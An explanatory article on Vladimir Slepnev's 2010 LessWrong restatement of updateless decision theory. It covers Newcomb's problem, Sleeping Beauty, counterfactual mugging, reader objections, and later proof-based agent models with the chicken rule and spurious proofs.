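# "Another attempt to explain UDT": Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 restatement of updateless decision theory

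## Predictors, copies and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

According to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice, in August 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that February. On most accounts of rational choice, an agent revises its probabilities based on what it observes, then picks the best action by the revised probabilities. An agent that follows UDT instead chooses by the weights it gave the possible universes before it observed anything, and it counts every place in those universes where its choice makes a difference.

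On 14 November 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, tried to explain updateless decision theory in plain words in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. He wrote for readers who already knew the standard puzzles and had at least tried to read Dai's original post. Other readers need to understand Newcomb's problem first.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), naming it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record (LessWrong writers call it Omega) has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that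 box, and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all this.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they cause. Taking a box now cannot change yesterday's forecast, so a CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. If it gives probability p to the million being there, the opaque box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is more for every p. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) includes a compact version of this argument in its appendix. Write a = 1 for taking both boxes and a = 0 for taking one, Y = 1 for a forecast of both boxes, x for the small prize and z for the large one. The payoff is xa + z(1 − Y). Since changing a does not change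 Y, moving a from 0 to 1 raises the payoff by exactly x.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs outcomes by their probability given the action, and here it favours the opposite choice, taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

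Philosophers are divided: in a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. The most common objection to CDT, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box ahead of time and still hold that taking one box is a mistake.

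Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays according to the choice it forecasts, however the agent arrives at that choice, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the problem punishes a particular style of reasoning. But it doesn't answer the causal theorist's main point, that leaving $1,000 behind causes no gain once the box is shut.

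### When the predictor is a copy

The causal argument looks weaker if a copy of the agent replaces the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two psychological twins in separate rooms, each of whom must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. These payoffs match the table above, with the twin's move replacing the forecast, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent reasons that her move cannot affect her twin's and that defecting pays $1,000 more either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each.

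It is odd to hold the other twin's move fixed while varying one's own when the same reasoning produces both moves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, yet anyone who reads 7336 on one will expect 7336 on the other. This is logical dependence, in which a program's output determines the outputs of other computations, whether or not it causes them. The same dependence holds between an agent's decision and the output of a predictor's accurate model of that agent.

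A defender of CDT can accept much of this. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a merely good predictor could work from statistical patterns, and that the rational agent takes both boxes against such a predictor. But Neal thinks a predictor could make near-perfect forecasts only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view, consciousness depends on how a mind works, whatever it runs on, so the simulated participant would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. The agent may then be the simulation, in which case its choice causes the million to go into the box, and CDT itself recommends taking one box.

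If Neal is right, the most dramatic cases no longer count against CDT. But the argument concerns human participants and depends on the simulation having an inner life. Dai's theory also covers cases where the agent is a program and the predictor can read its code, so that the predictor might deduce the output without running anything that resembles a mind.

### The program S

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S with access to its own source code. S receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y, its decision. Dai compares Y with an alternative Z by asking what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than Z.

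Any program that calls S on input X will receive Y and continue running with that value. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. Y also has logical consequences, a wider class that includes effects on programs that never call S. For example, a program might call S′, a different piece of code that always gives the same output as S for the same input, so the choice of Y also determines what S′ returns. The match can also be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs. A predictor's forecast is a logical consequence of Y.

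Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Nobody knows which program that is, so the designer gives S a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over combinations of their execution histories. When S receives X, it works out how probable each combination would be if it returned a given Y, and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected utility of returning that Y. It does this for every possible Y and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

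S never removes a universe from its list. If a program neither calls S with X nor otherwise depends on S's output for X, S can ignore that program when comparing outputs. Dai remarks that S need not set the program's probability to zero and rescale the others, and the theory is updateless in this sense.

Such an agent can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, S states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Its input X is the history of draws so far. The rule with the best average score over all orders of drawing is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left. S therefore answers 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as an ordinary Bayesian would. S receives the evidence through X and never changes the weights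 it gives to the possible orders of drawing.

All of this depends on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai assumed but did not supply. S cannot in general determine what follows mathematically from each of its possible outputs, so the subroutine "somehow" forms beliefs about the likely consequences. Dai called reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem and offered expected utility as a placeholder until someone solves it.

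This gap is large because it leaves S's choice in Newcomb's problem open. S takes one box if the subroutine finds that returning "one box" makes a forecast of "one box" much more likely. If the subroutine instead treats the forecast as independent of Y, S takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. The old dispute over Newcomb's problem therefore becomes a dispute about how the subroutine should work, which Dai's description of S does not settle.

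### From single outputs to whole maps

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the procedure out in symbols. E stands for a sequence of execution histories, one for each program on the list, and U(E) for its utility. M is the mathematical intuition: M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y these probabilities add up to 1. The 2009 version of the theory, which Dai later called UDT1, gives each output the score

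EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and returns the Y that scores highest. McAllister notes that Dai did not go into how M works, so its access to the programs' source code forms no part of the definition.

The formula simplifies when the agent's preferences about one universe do not depend on what happens in another. U(E) then splits into a sum, w1·u1(E1) + w2·u2(E2) + ..., where each w is a universe weight, a fixed number for how much that universe counts. Slepnev's post uses this form.

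Six months after his first post, Dai found a case where UDT1 can go wrong. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells them it has done so. Each copy knows its number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2. Suppose it implies that copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, so both options are worth nothing. Suppose instead that choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B. By symmetry, choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses A, so both options are worth $10. Copy 1 then has no reason to prefer either option and might as well choose A. Copy 2 runs the same code, so it also chooses A, and neither copy gets anything.

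Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares whole maps from inputs to outputs. Here there are four.

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for first place. The program breaks the tie by some fixed rule, and because both copies run the same program they settle on the same map. Only then does each copy look up the entry for its own number. In McAllister's notation, with f for a map, the score becomes

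EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

and the algorithm, having found the best map f\*, returns f\*(X). The calculation does not depend on X, so an agent that remembers f\* never has to repeat it. The first search can be very long, however, since k possible outputs and n possible inputs make k to the power n maps.

The first formula allows an M that favours A on input 1 and B on input 2, and with that M the copies would collect their money. A defender of UDT1 might therefore blame M rather than the rule, but whoever wrote such an M would have had to solve the coordination problem beforehand and build in the answer.

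LessWrong's reference article, *Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a second example, in which only one map is best. An agent sees how a coin landed and asks for $10 or $20. It gets the money only if a simulation of it that saw the other side asks for the same sum. A UDT1 agent that expects its counterpart to say $10 does best to say $10 too. UDT1.1 compares the maps and asks for $20 whichever side it sees. Dai considered this fix straightforward only when all the agents have the same source code and preferences, and he left the general case open.

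Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, identify two separate ideas in Dai's theory. The first is to choose a policy, a complete map from observations to actions, before conditioning on any observation. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued for something like this in 1994. The second is to consider the consequences of the algorithm's output wherever that output matters, rather than the consequences of one physical act. They credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with finding the second idea independently, and say that nobody had formalized it satisfactorily as of 2015.

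### Earlier work and earlier explanations

Dai wrote his 2009 post partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish his timeless decision theory, which had similar aims and came out as a paper in 2010. Vladimir Nesov contributed the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where Omega asks for $100 after a coin toss that might have brought the agent $10,000. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), he explained how an agent can control a program with no parameters. His work on ambient control led to a variant of UDT that, as LessWrong's *Ambient decision theory* defines it, replaces the mathematical intuition with first-order logic.

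Slepnev mentions "previous attempts" at explaining UDT, and his post links to one from May 2010, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010). That post set aside most of Dai's talk of AI and source code and reduced the theory to one instruction, which is to choose the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility, calculated with the probabilities the agent started with. It used tree diagrams to show how the instruction applies to Newcomb's problem and related problems. Some readers praised the summary, but several said it had not helped them. When one complained that the post had pages of discussion and diagrams but only one sentence on what UDT is, AlephNeil replied that there was not very much more to it.

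## What the 2010 post says and how readers objected

AlephNeil had reduced UDT to one instruction about strategies. Slepnev took a different approach in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. He delayed using the phrase "decision theory", which he thought hopelessly muddled, and started with what people mean by "truth" and "probability". He warned at the start that the post had no new results and that many readers would find it obvious.

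### Sleeping Beauty

He opens with a well-known puzzle about memory loss. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking feels the same to her. Philosophers usually ask what probability she should assign to heads when she wakes. Some say 1/2, since the coin is fair and she knew that she would wake at least once. Others say 1/3, since over many runs a third of her wakings follow heads.

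Slepnev asks whether it is meaningful for Beauty to wonder if today is Monday or Tuesday. He admits the question sounds stupid, because of course there is a fact about what day it is. There also seems to be a fact about whether someone is the real person or a simulation, which is why people talk about the probability of being one or the other. In his account, Dai's core idea is that an agent can act as if there were no such fact. Slepnev writes that "you're all your copies at once," and that Beauty should think it is both days until she learns which it is.

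The claim is about how to act. For example, suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads, and that she makes the same decision each time. If she accepts, she loses $3 after heads and wins $4 after tails, an average gain of $0.50, so she should accept. If the experimenters honoured only Monday's bet, she would lose $3 or win $2, an average loss of $0.50, so she should refuse. She can decide in both cases without assigning a probability to today being Monday. AlephNeil had also drawn the puzzle as a decision problem in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, while noting that people usually pose it as a question about probabilities.

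### The rule

Slepnev then states the general rule. The agent begins with a weight for each possible universe, which it never changes, and a utility function over what happens in each universe. When it faces a decision, it finds all its copies, in any universe, that face the same decision with the same information. Slepnev calls this collection an information set, a term from game theory. The agent then picks the decision that logically implies the highest sum of utilities, each multiplied by the weight of its universe.

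He gives the rule in words, but it is easy to write down. Let w_i be the weight of universe i, and let u_i(a) be the utility of universe i if the agent's decision at this information set is a. The agent picks the a that maximizes

Σ_i w_i · u_i(a)

The sum covers every universe, including those where the agent never faces this decision. But the agent chooses for one information set at a time, as in UDT1. Dai's two numbered copies have different information, so they choose separately and can still both choose A and win nothing.

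Slepnev's restatement relies heavily on the words "logically implies". Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine gave only probabilities for the consequences of an output. Slepnev writes as though each decision determined a definite utility in each universe, and he does not explain how an agent would find that utility.

### How ordinary updating comes back

Slepnev argues that an agent that never revises its weights can still use evidence, because useful information enters through the information set. Universes where the agent's copies know something different "only add a constant term" to the sum, because the present decision cannot affect them.

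A card bet illustrates the arithmetic. A dealer has two decks of red and black cards, one 75% red and the other 75% black. He picks a deck by tossing a fair coin and shows the agent one card from it. The agent may then bet that the deck is the mostly red one, winning $10 if right and losing $20 if wrong. Suppose the card is red.

| Deck | Card | Weight | Agent bets on seeing red | Agent declines on seeing red |
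|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly red | Red | 3/8 | +$10 | $0 |
| Mostly black | Red | 1/8 | −$20 | $0 |
| Mostly red | Black | 1/8 | x | x |
| Mostly black | Black | 3/8 | y | y |

Here x and y are the amounts the agent makes when it sees a black card. They add C = x/8 + 3y/8 to the sum, whatever the agent does on seeing red. Betting is therefore worth 3/8 × $10 − 1/8 × $20 + C = $1.25 + C, and declining is worth C, so the agent bets.

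A Bayesian who sees the red card raises the probability of the mostly red deck from 1/2 to 3/4 and values the bet at 3/4 × $10 − 1/4 × $20 = $2.50. This equals $1.25 divided by 1/2, the total weight of the universes with a red card. Updating drops the constant and rescales the rest, so it cannot change the order of the options. Slepnev wrote that the information set takes the evidence into account "magically". JGWeissman, a commenter who otherwise agreed with the passage, objected to that word. The objection was fair, since the effect follows from simple algebra.

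Another commenter, Vladimir_M, was still unsure of this point after reading both Dai's post and Slepnev's, so he restated it in terms of Dai's program S. In his restatement, S's output for input X changes only the terms for programs that might call S with X, and this restriction replaces Bayesian updating. Slepnev replied that Vladimir_M seemed to understand it correctly. Nesov went further and denied that observations are new knowledge. In his view, an observation produces a different agent, which can affect different places in the world.

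### The sealed box

Slepnev says he came to understand UDT through a question about physics. In an earlier post, *The Strong Occam's Razor*, he had asked whether it makes sense to believe one physical theory over another that makes the same predictions. In one example, a human is in a sealed box, and under the ordinary laws of physics, pushing a button causes him pain that nobody outside will ever detect. But the laws might contain a local exception that protects him. Nobody outside could tell the two sets of laws apart by observation, so someone might conclude that pushing the button is morally no different from leaving it alone.

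According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, there is no fact about which theory is correct, but the agent should still leave the button alone because it has copies in both kinds of universe, and the universes with simpler laws have more weight. Slepnev uses the Solomonoff prior, which weights each possible universe by the length of the program that generates it. In the usual version, every extra bit halves the weight. If the exception takes 20 more bits to write, a universe with it gets about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one, so the harm from pressing the button counts almost in full.

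When Nesov asked what had changed his mind, Slepnev said he had been reading Yudkowsky on the "implied invisible", things that a good theory implies exist even though nobody can ever observe them. He had felt a tension between caring about physics only for its predictions and thinking that unobservable events can matter morally, and UDT resolved it neatly enough for him.

An ordinary Bayesian with the same simplicity prior would give the exception a probability of about one in a million and would also leave the button alone. UDT adds an interpretation in which nobody has to say which theory is true. On either account, the decision depends on the weights, so an agent that gave most of its weight to universes with the exception could push the button without qualms.

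JGWeissman pointed out that the possible universes would include one described by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, along with a separate single-world universe for every way the wave function could collapse. Slepnev agreed, and thought that an agent with a simplicity prior should act as if many-worlds were true wherever the two interpretations differ morally.

### Counterfactual mugging

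UDT and ordinary updating recommend different choices in counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin, and it lands tails. Omega then asks the agent for $100 and explains that after heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay after tails. Nesov's original *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that the agent's choice changes nothing else in reality.

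Dai wrote this as a short program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with an agent that starts with $100. He swapped heads and tails, but the table uses Nesov's version, as Slepnev did, with a perfect forecast.

| Decision when asked | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates on tails compares $0 with $100 and refuses, while an agent that follows UDT compares the averages and pays. One reader, NihilCredo, asked how learning the result of the coin flip could fail to matter. Slepnev answered that under UDT "you don't even notice the fact" of being in the tails-universe. There are two universes whose weights don't change, and the decision affects both.

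Dai's argument allows Omega to be an imperfect predictor, as long as choosing to pay makes a forecast of payment more likely by a large enough margin. Let q be the chance that Omega forecasts payment if the agent would pay, and r the chance if it would refuse. With Dai's figures, paying costs $100 in a universe of weight 1/2 and raises the expected prize in the other by (q − r) × $10,000. Paying is better when q − r exceeds 0.01, so a predictor that is right 51% of the time, whichever way the agent would choose, is accurate enough.

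About two years after the post appeared, a reader called Normal_Anomaly pointed out an apparent contradiction. Slepnev had written that a decision cannot affect universes where the agent's copies have different knowledge. The agent in the heads-universe knows that the coin landed heads, so by that rule a decision made on seeing tails could not bring in $10,000 there. The commenter pengvado replied that Omega's reasoning about what the agent would do on seeing tails is itself an instance of the agent with tails as its input, even though the coin landed heads and the reasoning need not be a conscious simulation.

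Slepnev had said much the same to NihilCredo. In the heads-universe, whatever determines Omega's payment depends on the decision, and this could be any computation that provably returns the same answer. The reply works, but it also shows that the post's wording is too narrow, because a universe can contain both a copy with different knowledge and, inside Omega, a computation that depends on the present decision. Vladimir_M's restatement is too narrow in the same way, because it mentions only programs that call S. In Dai's program, the universe with the prize calls Omega's prediction function rather than calling S directly, so the agent must work out what that function will return.

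Someone who accepts all this can still object to paying. An agent that has seen tails loses $100 for certain, and the prize belongs to a universe that it may regard as unreal. LessWrong users have discussed a symmetric version without this loss. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing. This is a strong argument for caring about the other side of the coin in the symmetric case. In Nesov's case, an agent that pays after tails is worse off than one that refuses, and the only argument for paying is the higher average payoff across both outcomes.

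### Disputes over the weights

AlephNeil asked whether the universe weights were just probabilities under another name or a measure of how much an agent cares about each universe. In the second case, two agents could have different weights without either being wrong, which seemed hard to reconcile with a single correct Solomonoff prior.

Slepnev replied, "If the weights are probabilities, then what are they probabilities of?" He compared the agent to a sorting algorithm that receives the array (1, 3, 2). Many universes may run that algorithm on that array, and it is "in" all of them at once. From the computation's point of view, there is no fact about which one it is in. He added that UDT works with any prior. He said the Solomonoff prior could not be the final answer anyway, because it depends on the choice of programming language, and he was content to apply UDT to small puzzles.

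The sorting example answers one version of AlephNeil's question. If the agent is in every universe that runs it, the weights cannot be its probabilities of being in one universe and no other. But they enter the sum as probabilities would, and the example doesn't show where they should come from. Their source matters for the sealed box because the length of a universe's shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes that length by at most a fixed number of bits, but the number can easily be more than 20, and in some languages the universe with the exception has the shorter program. If any prior will do, UDT alone does not rule out pushing the button.

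Nesov objected to the prior for a different reason. He thought the parts of UDT about computable worlds and a universal prior were "simply wrong for most preferences", including human ones, though he valued the theory as an unconfused way to think about a decision problem. Slepnev replied with a defence he credited to Yudkowsky, that someone who uses a Solomonoff-type prior is only trying to outperform all computable agents and need not believe the universe is computable. Nesov asked what the agents would be outperformed at. If the answer was prediction, he did not see why that should be interesting, especially in a universe that no program can compute. Slepnev said he was not sure how the defence fitted with UDT.

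Elsewhere in the comments, Slepnev said he did not count the universal prior as part of UDT proper. This seems the better reply to Nesov, but it means he has to give up the sealed-box argument in its general form, because that argument depends on weights that favour simple laws.

### Evidence, reputation and computing power

Vaniver made the most sweeping objection in the comments, arguing that a theory that ignores evidence is terrible and that one that merely updates in a bizarre way has no clear advantage over normal updating. Vaniver argued that a blackjack player has no reason to think about the cards that turned up in other universes, and that no one should buy a lottery ticket they know has lost in the hope that the seller would have made the same offer with a winning one. Vaniver considered this sort of reasoning an example of the sunk cost fallacy and thought that caring about one's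 reputation would handle the puzzles more simply.

Slepnev answered the blackjack example by pointing to the constant term. What the player does with these cards does not imply what she would do with others, so UDT agrees with CDT at the table. The same reasoning applies to the lottery ticket. An ordinary seller does not forecast who would buy a losing ticket, so buying one changes nothing in the universe where the ticket wins. JGWeissman compared the two theories to relativity and Newtonian physics, which agree about slow-moving objects. JGWeissman also asked what earlier investment there was in counterfactual mugging. Reputation cannot explain paying there either, because Nesov stipulated that the agent's response has no further effects.

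Vaniver's fallback was that such problems cannot exist. Slepnev tried a more everyday case, arguing that it makes sense to retaliate against bullies even at great harm to oneself, because the expectation of retaliation protects counterfactual versions of the victim. He conceded that real bullies pick their victims through some ordinary causal process. Vaniver replied that whether to stand up to a bully depends on whether the later benefits to oneself and others justify it, and that nonexistent selves would not change the answer. Vaniver seems right about this example. When asked more than a decade later for practical applications, Slepnev's list included amnesia, identical copies, players with aligned interests, and predictors that need not be perfect.

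Vaniver also pointed out that checking whether a decision affects other universes takes effort. JGWeissman wanted a complete understanding of UDT to include a way for an agent with limited computing power to approximate it. People who solve counterfactual mugging give heads and tails equal weight only because they see no reason why the Solomonoff prior should favour one, so they already rely on their uncertainty about a calculation they cannot carry out. Nobody answered JGWeissman directly, and Slepnev's reply to Vaniver did not supply an approximation. Slepnev said that UDT is supposed to be about fundamental mathematics, and that the ideal has to be clear before anyone builds approximations to it. He added that real numbers defined as infinite binary expansions are also impractical for computation but still worth defining properly.

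### Simple and general UDT

Slepnev ended *Another attempt to explain UDT* with a warning against switching to "True Believer mode". He wrote that UDT, like Bayesianism, utilitarianism and the many-worlds interpretation, is irresistible to a certain type of person who prizes clarity. He also wondered what it could mean to call a theory true when it denies our primitive notion of truth. He found the idea fruitful and planned to keep contributing mathematics to it, but he said in the comments that he was still "on the fence" about accepting it.

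Slepnev later became more confident about one part. Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* had offered a toy version of UDT for simple puzzles because Slepnev's own models in formal logic were rather heavyweight for them. Slepnev's February 2014 response, *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014), built an equivalent model from standard game theory. It represents a decision problem as a tree in which chance picks the branch at some nodes, the player picks it at others, and each path ends in a utility. The player knows only which information set she is in, and the solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility.

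The absent-minded driver fits this model well. He comes to two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. With the usual payoffs, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which has a maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. This assumes he can make a fresh random choice at each exit. Scott Garrabrant objected in the comments that a deterministic program may have no way to do that. Slepnev thought it reasonable to let the driver flip a coin, but agreed that the model could do without randomness.

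The solution in the 2014 model is a whole strategy, so the model also handles Dai's numbered copies, which the 2010 rule does not. For counterfactual mugging, the tree needs an extra decision node on the heads branch to represent Omega's simulation of the player. This node is in the same information set as the node on the tails branch. Slepnev noted that some people are happy with the extra node while others find it confusing.

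Slepnev later called this sort of theory "simple UDT", in a LessWrong thread that Kaj Sotala opened on 31 March 2014 for readers who had not understood particular articles. It applies when the agent knows the set of possible histories and where all its instances are within them. He considered it the complete and correct solution to such problems, and granted that a reader might find it trivial.

"General UDT" is for problems whose descriptions don't identify the agent's instances. Slepnev's example was a program running on a computer inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The program has a complete description of the grid's starting state, and its output moves robot arms inside the grid. Some automata run equally well backwards, so the program has no general notion of cause to use. It has to find its own instances in the description and work out what would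 follow logically from each possible output. Slepnev wrote that provability in a formal theory is one way to make "follow logically" precise, though it has many problems.

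## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

Three months before he explained UDT in plain words, Slepnev tried out the idea that "logically implies" means "provably implies." His August 2010 post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, describes a program that chooses by proving theorems about its own actions. It proves them in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalization. He said it built on Nesov's ambient control, which built on Dai's UDT, which built on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

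### The agent and the world as programs

The model consists of two deterministic programs, world() and agent(). The program world() takes no input, calls agent() and returns a utility. The program agent() can read the source code of both programs and returns a number that stands for an action. The task is to write an agent() that achieves high utility in many worlds without knowing those worlds in advance.

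Slepnev's agent goes through all proofs up to a fixed length, looking for statements of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u". It returns the a from the proved statement with the highest u.

For Newcomb's problem, world() calls agent() once to fill the opaque box and once to calculate the payout. Suppose 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both. Replacing both calls with 1 gives $1,000,000, and replacing them with 2 gives $1,000. The implication from each choice to its payout therefore has a short proof that doesn't depend on how agent() works. The agent finds both proofs and returns 1.

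The agent is deterministic, so "agent() returns 2" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies every statement. Returning 2 therefore implies a payoff of $1,000, but it also implies a payoff of a billion dollars. Slepnev's explanation was that the agent must actually receive the payoff in the best implication it finds, because it makes the premise true by acting on it.

A commenter worked out why the billion-dollar implication doesn't affect the agent's choice. Suppose the agent had proved two different payoffs for action 2. Together they would imply that returning 2 is contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could also prove an enormous payoff for action 2, and would then return 2. But PA can prove what a halting program returns by tracing its steps, so PA would prove both that the agent returns 2 and that it doesn't, which is impossible if PA is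 consistent. PA can still trace the whole search to prove that the agent doesn't return 2, but that proof is too long for the agent to find.

Another commenter asked what Slepnev's approach added to the much simpler method of replacing each call to agent() with a constant, running the world, and keeping the best constant. Slepnev admitted that it added little when the calls are easy to spot. But an agent that searches for proofs can also find other programs that provably return the same value as it does. Nesov used such a case in *Controlling Constant Programs*, where the predictor is a separate program with the same output as the agent, like Dai's S′. An agent that can prove the two programs agree takes one box, while one that varies only the visible call to agent() takes both, as a CDT agent does. The proof search finds such matches between programs, a task Dai had left to his mathematical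 intuition subroutine.

### Spurious counterfactuals

A spurious counterfactual is a provable statement "if I did a, utility would be u" that holds only because the agent does not do a. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and the first thing it proves about the $10 is "if I took the $10, I would get nothing." It then takes the $5. The statement about the $10 is true because its premise is false, and the agent has made no logical error.

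The August agent avoids this trap because it collects every proof up to the limit before acting. But the limit must be high enough to include the ordinary proofs about each action, and Slepnev later called it a magic constant that nobody can derive from the world program alone. An agent with no limit has to decide when to stop looking, and it may stop after finding a spurious proof but before finding an ordinary one.

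The same problem can affect agents that rely on estimated probabilities of logical statements. A commenter on the August post imagined such an agent in a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. An "evil" estimator could assign 99% probability to both "action 1 pays 1" and "action 2 pays 5". The agent would then take action 2, and both statements would be true. Checking a mathematical intuition subroutine for accuracy would therefore not be enough to make it safe to use. Slepnev replied that the distinction between truth and provability seemed to be "the heart of decision theory".

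### The oracle and the chicken rule

In December 2011 Slepnev published a model that needs no length limit, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. The agent uses it only to find out whether a formal system S proves a given statement. It then follows three steps:

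1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is u". Give up if some action has no such u.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev described as playing chicken with the universe. Nesov said he had worked the rule out explicitly that April, phrasing it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

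Slepnev used two lemmas to prove that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that S proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000. Both payoffs follow from the code of the universe alone. The second is that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S also proved that taking one box pays $42. Since the payoff can't be both $42 and $1,000,000, S would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent finds only these two payoffs and picks the action with the larger one.

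S can't prove the second lemma. A proof in S that S fails to prove some statement would also prove that S is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Slepnev thought this was why the method works: the universe is deterministic, but the agent's choice lies "just out of the formal system's reach".

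The model defines an optimal action, which had been hard to do for a deterministic universe, where only one action is possible. An action is optimal relative to S if S proves a utility for every action and this one's is the highest. The definition assumes that S is sound and that every action has a provable utility, and the agent needs an oracle that no ordinary computer can provide. Slepnev acknowledged that actions without a provable utility are common in games between players who differ. A reader proposed assigning such actions a utility of zero, and Slepnev agreed that this would work but was uncomfortable calling the resulting choice optimal.

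### A valid proof for the smaller prize

Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012) gives a full example, in which action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. The agent checks a proof it receives from another program, Q. If the proof is valid and establishes that some action pays u while every alternative pays at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides on its own.

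Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5." X looks false, because action 2 yields 10. Q searches for a proof of X and passes it on if it finds one.

Suppose X has a proof. Q finds it, the agent accepts it, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X is provable, X is true, and PA can prove this implication.

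By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if X is provable, then X" also proves X. PA therefore proves X, Q finds the proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that the theorem strengthens the self-reference behind Gödel's result. If X is a contradiction, then "if X is provable, then X" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves the contradiction.

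Q is obviously rigged, and the agent has no chicken rule. But Slepnev thought the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the world runs a long computation before returning the 10. An ordinary proof that action 2 is best has to work through that computation, while the spurious proof doesn't depend on it and can stay short. A designer who innocently made the agent look first at actions likely to have short proofs could end up with an agent that finds the spurious one. If the long computation returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might still take action 1 because of the spurious proof, but action 1 would then be the right choice.

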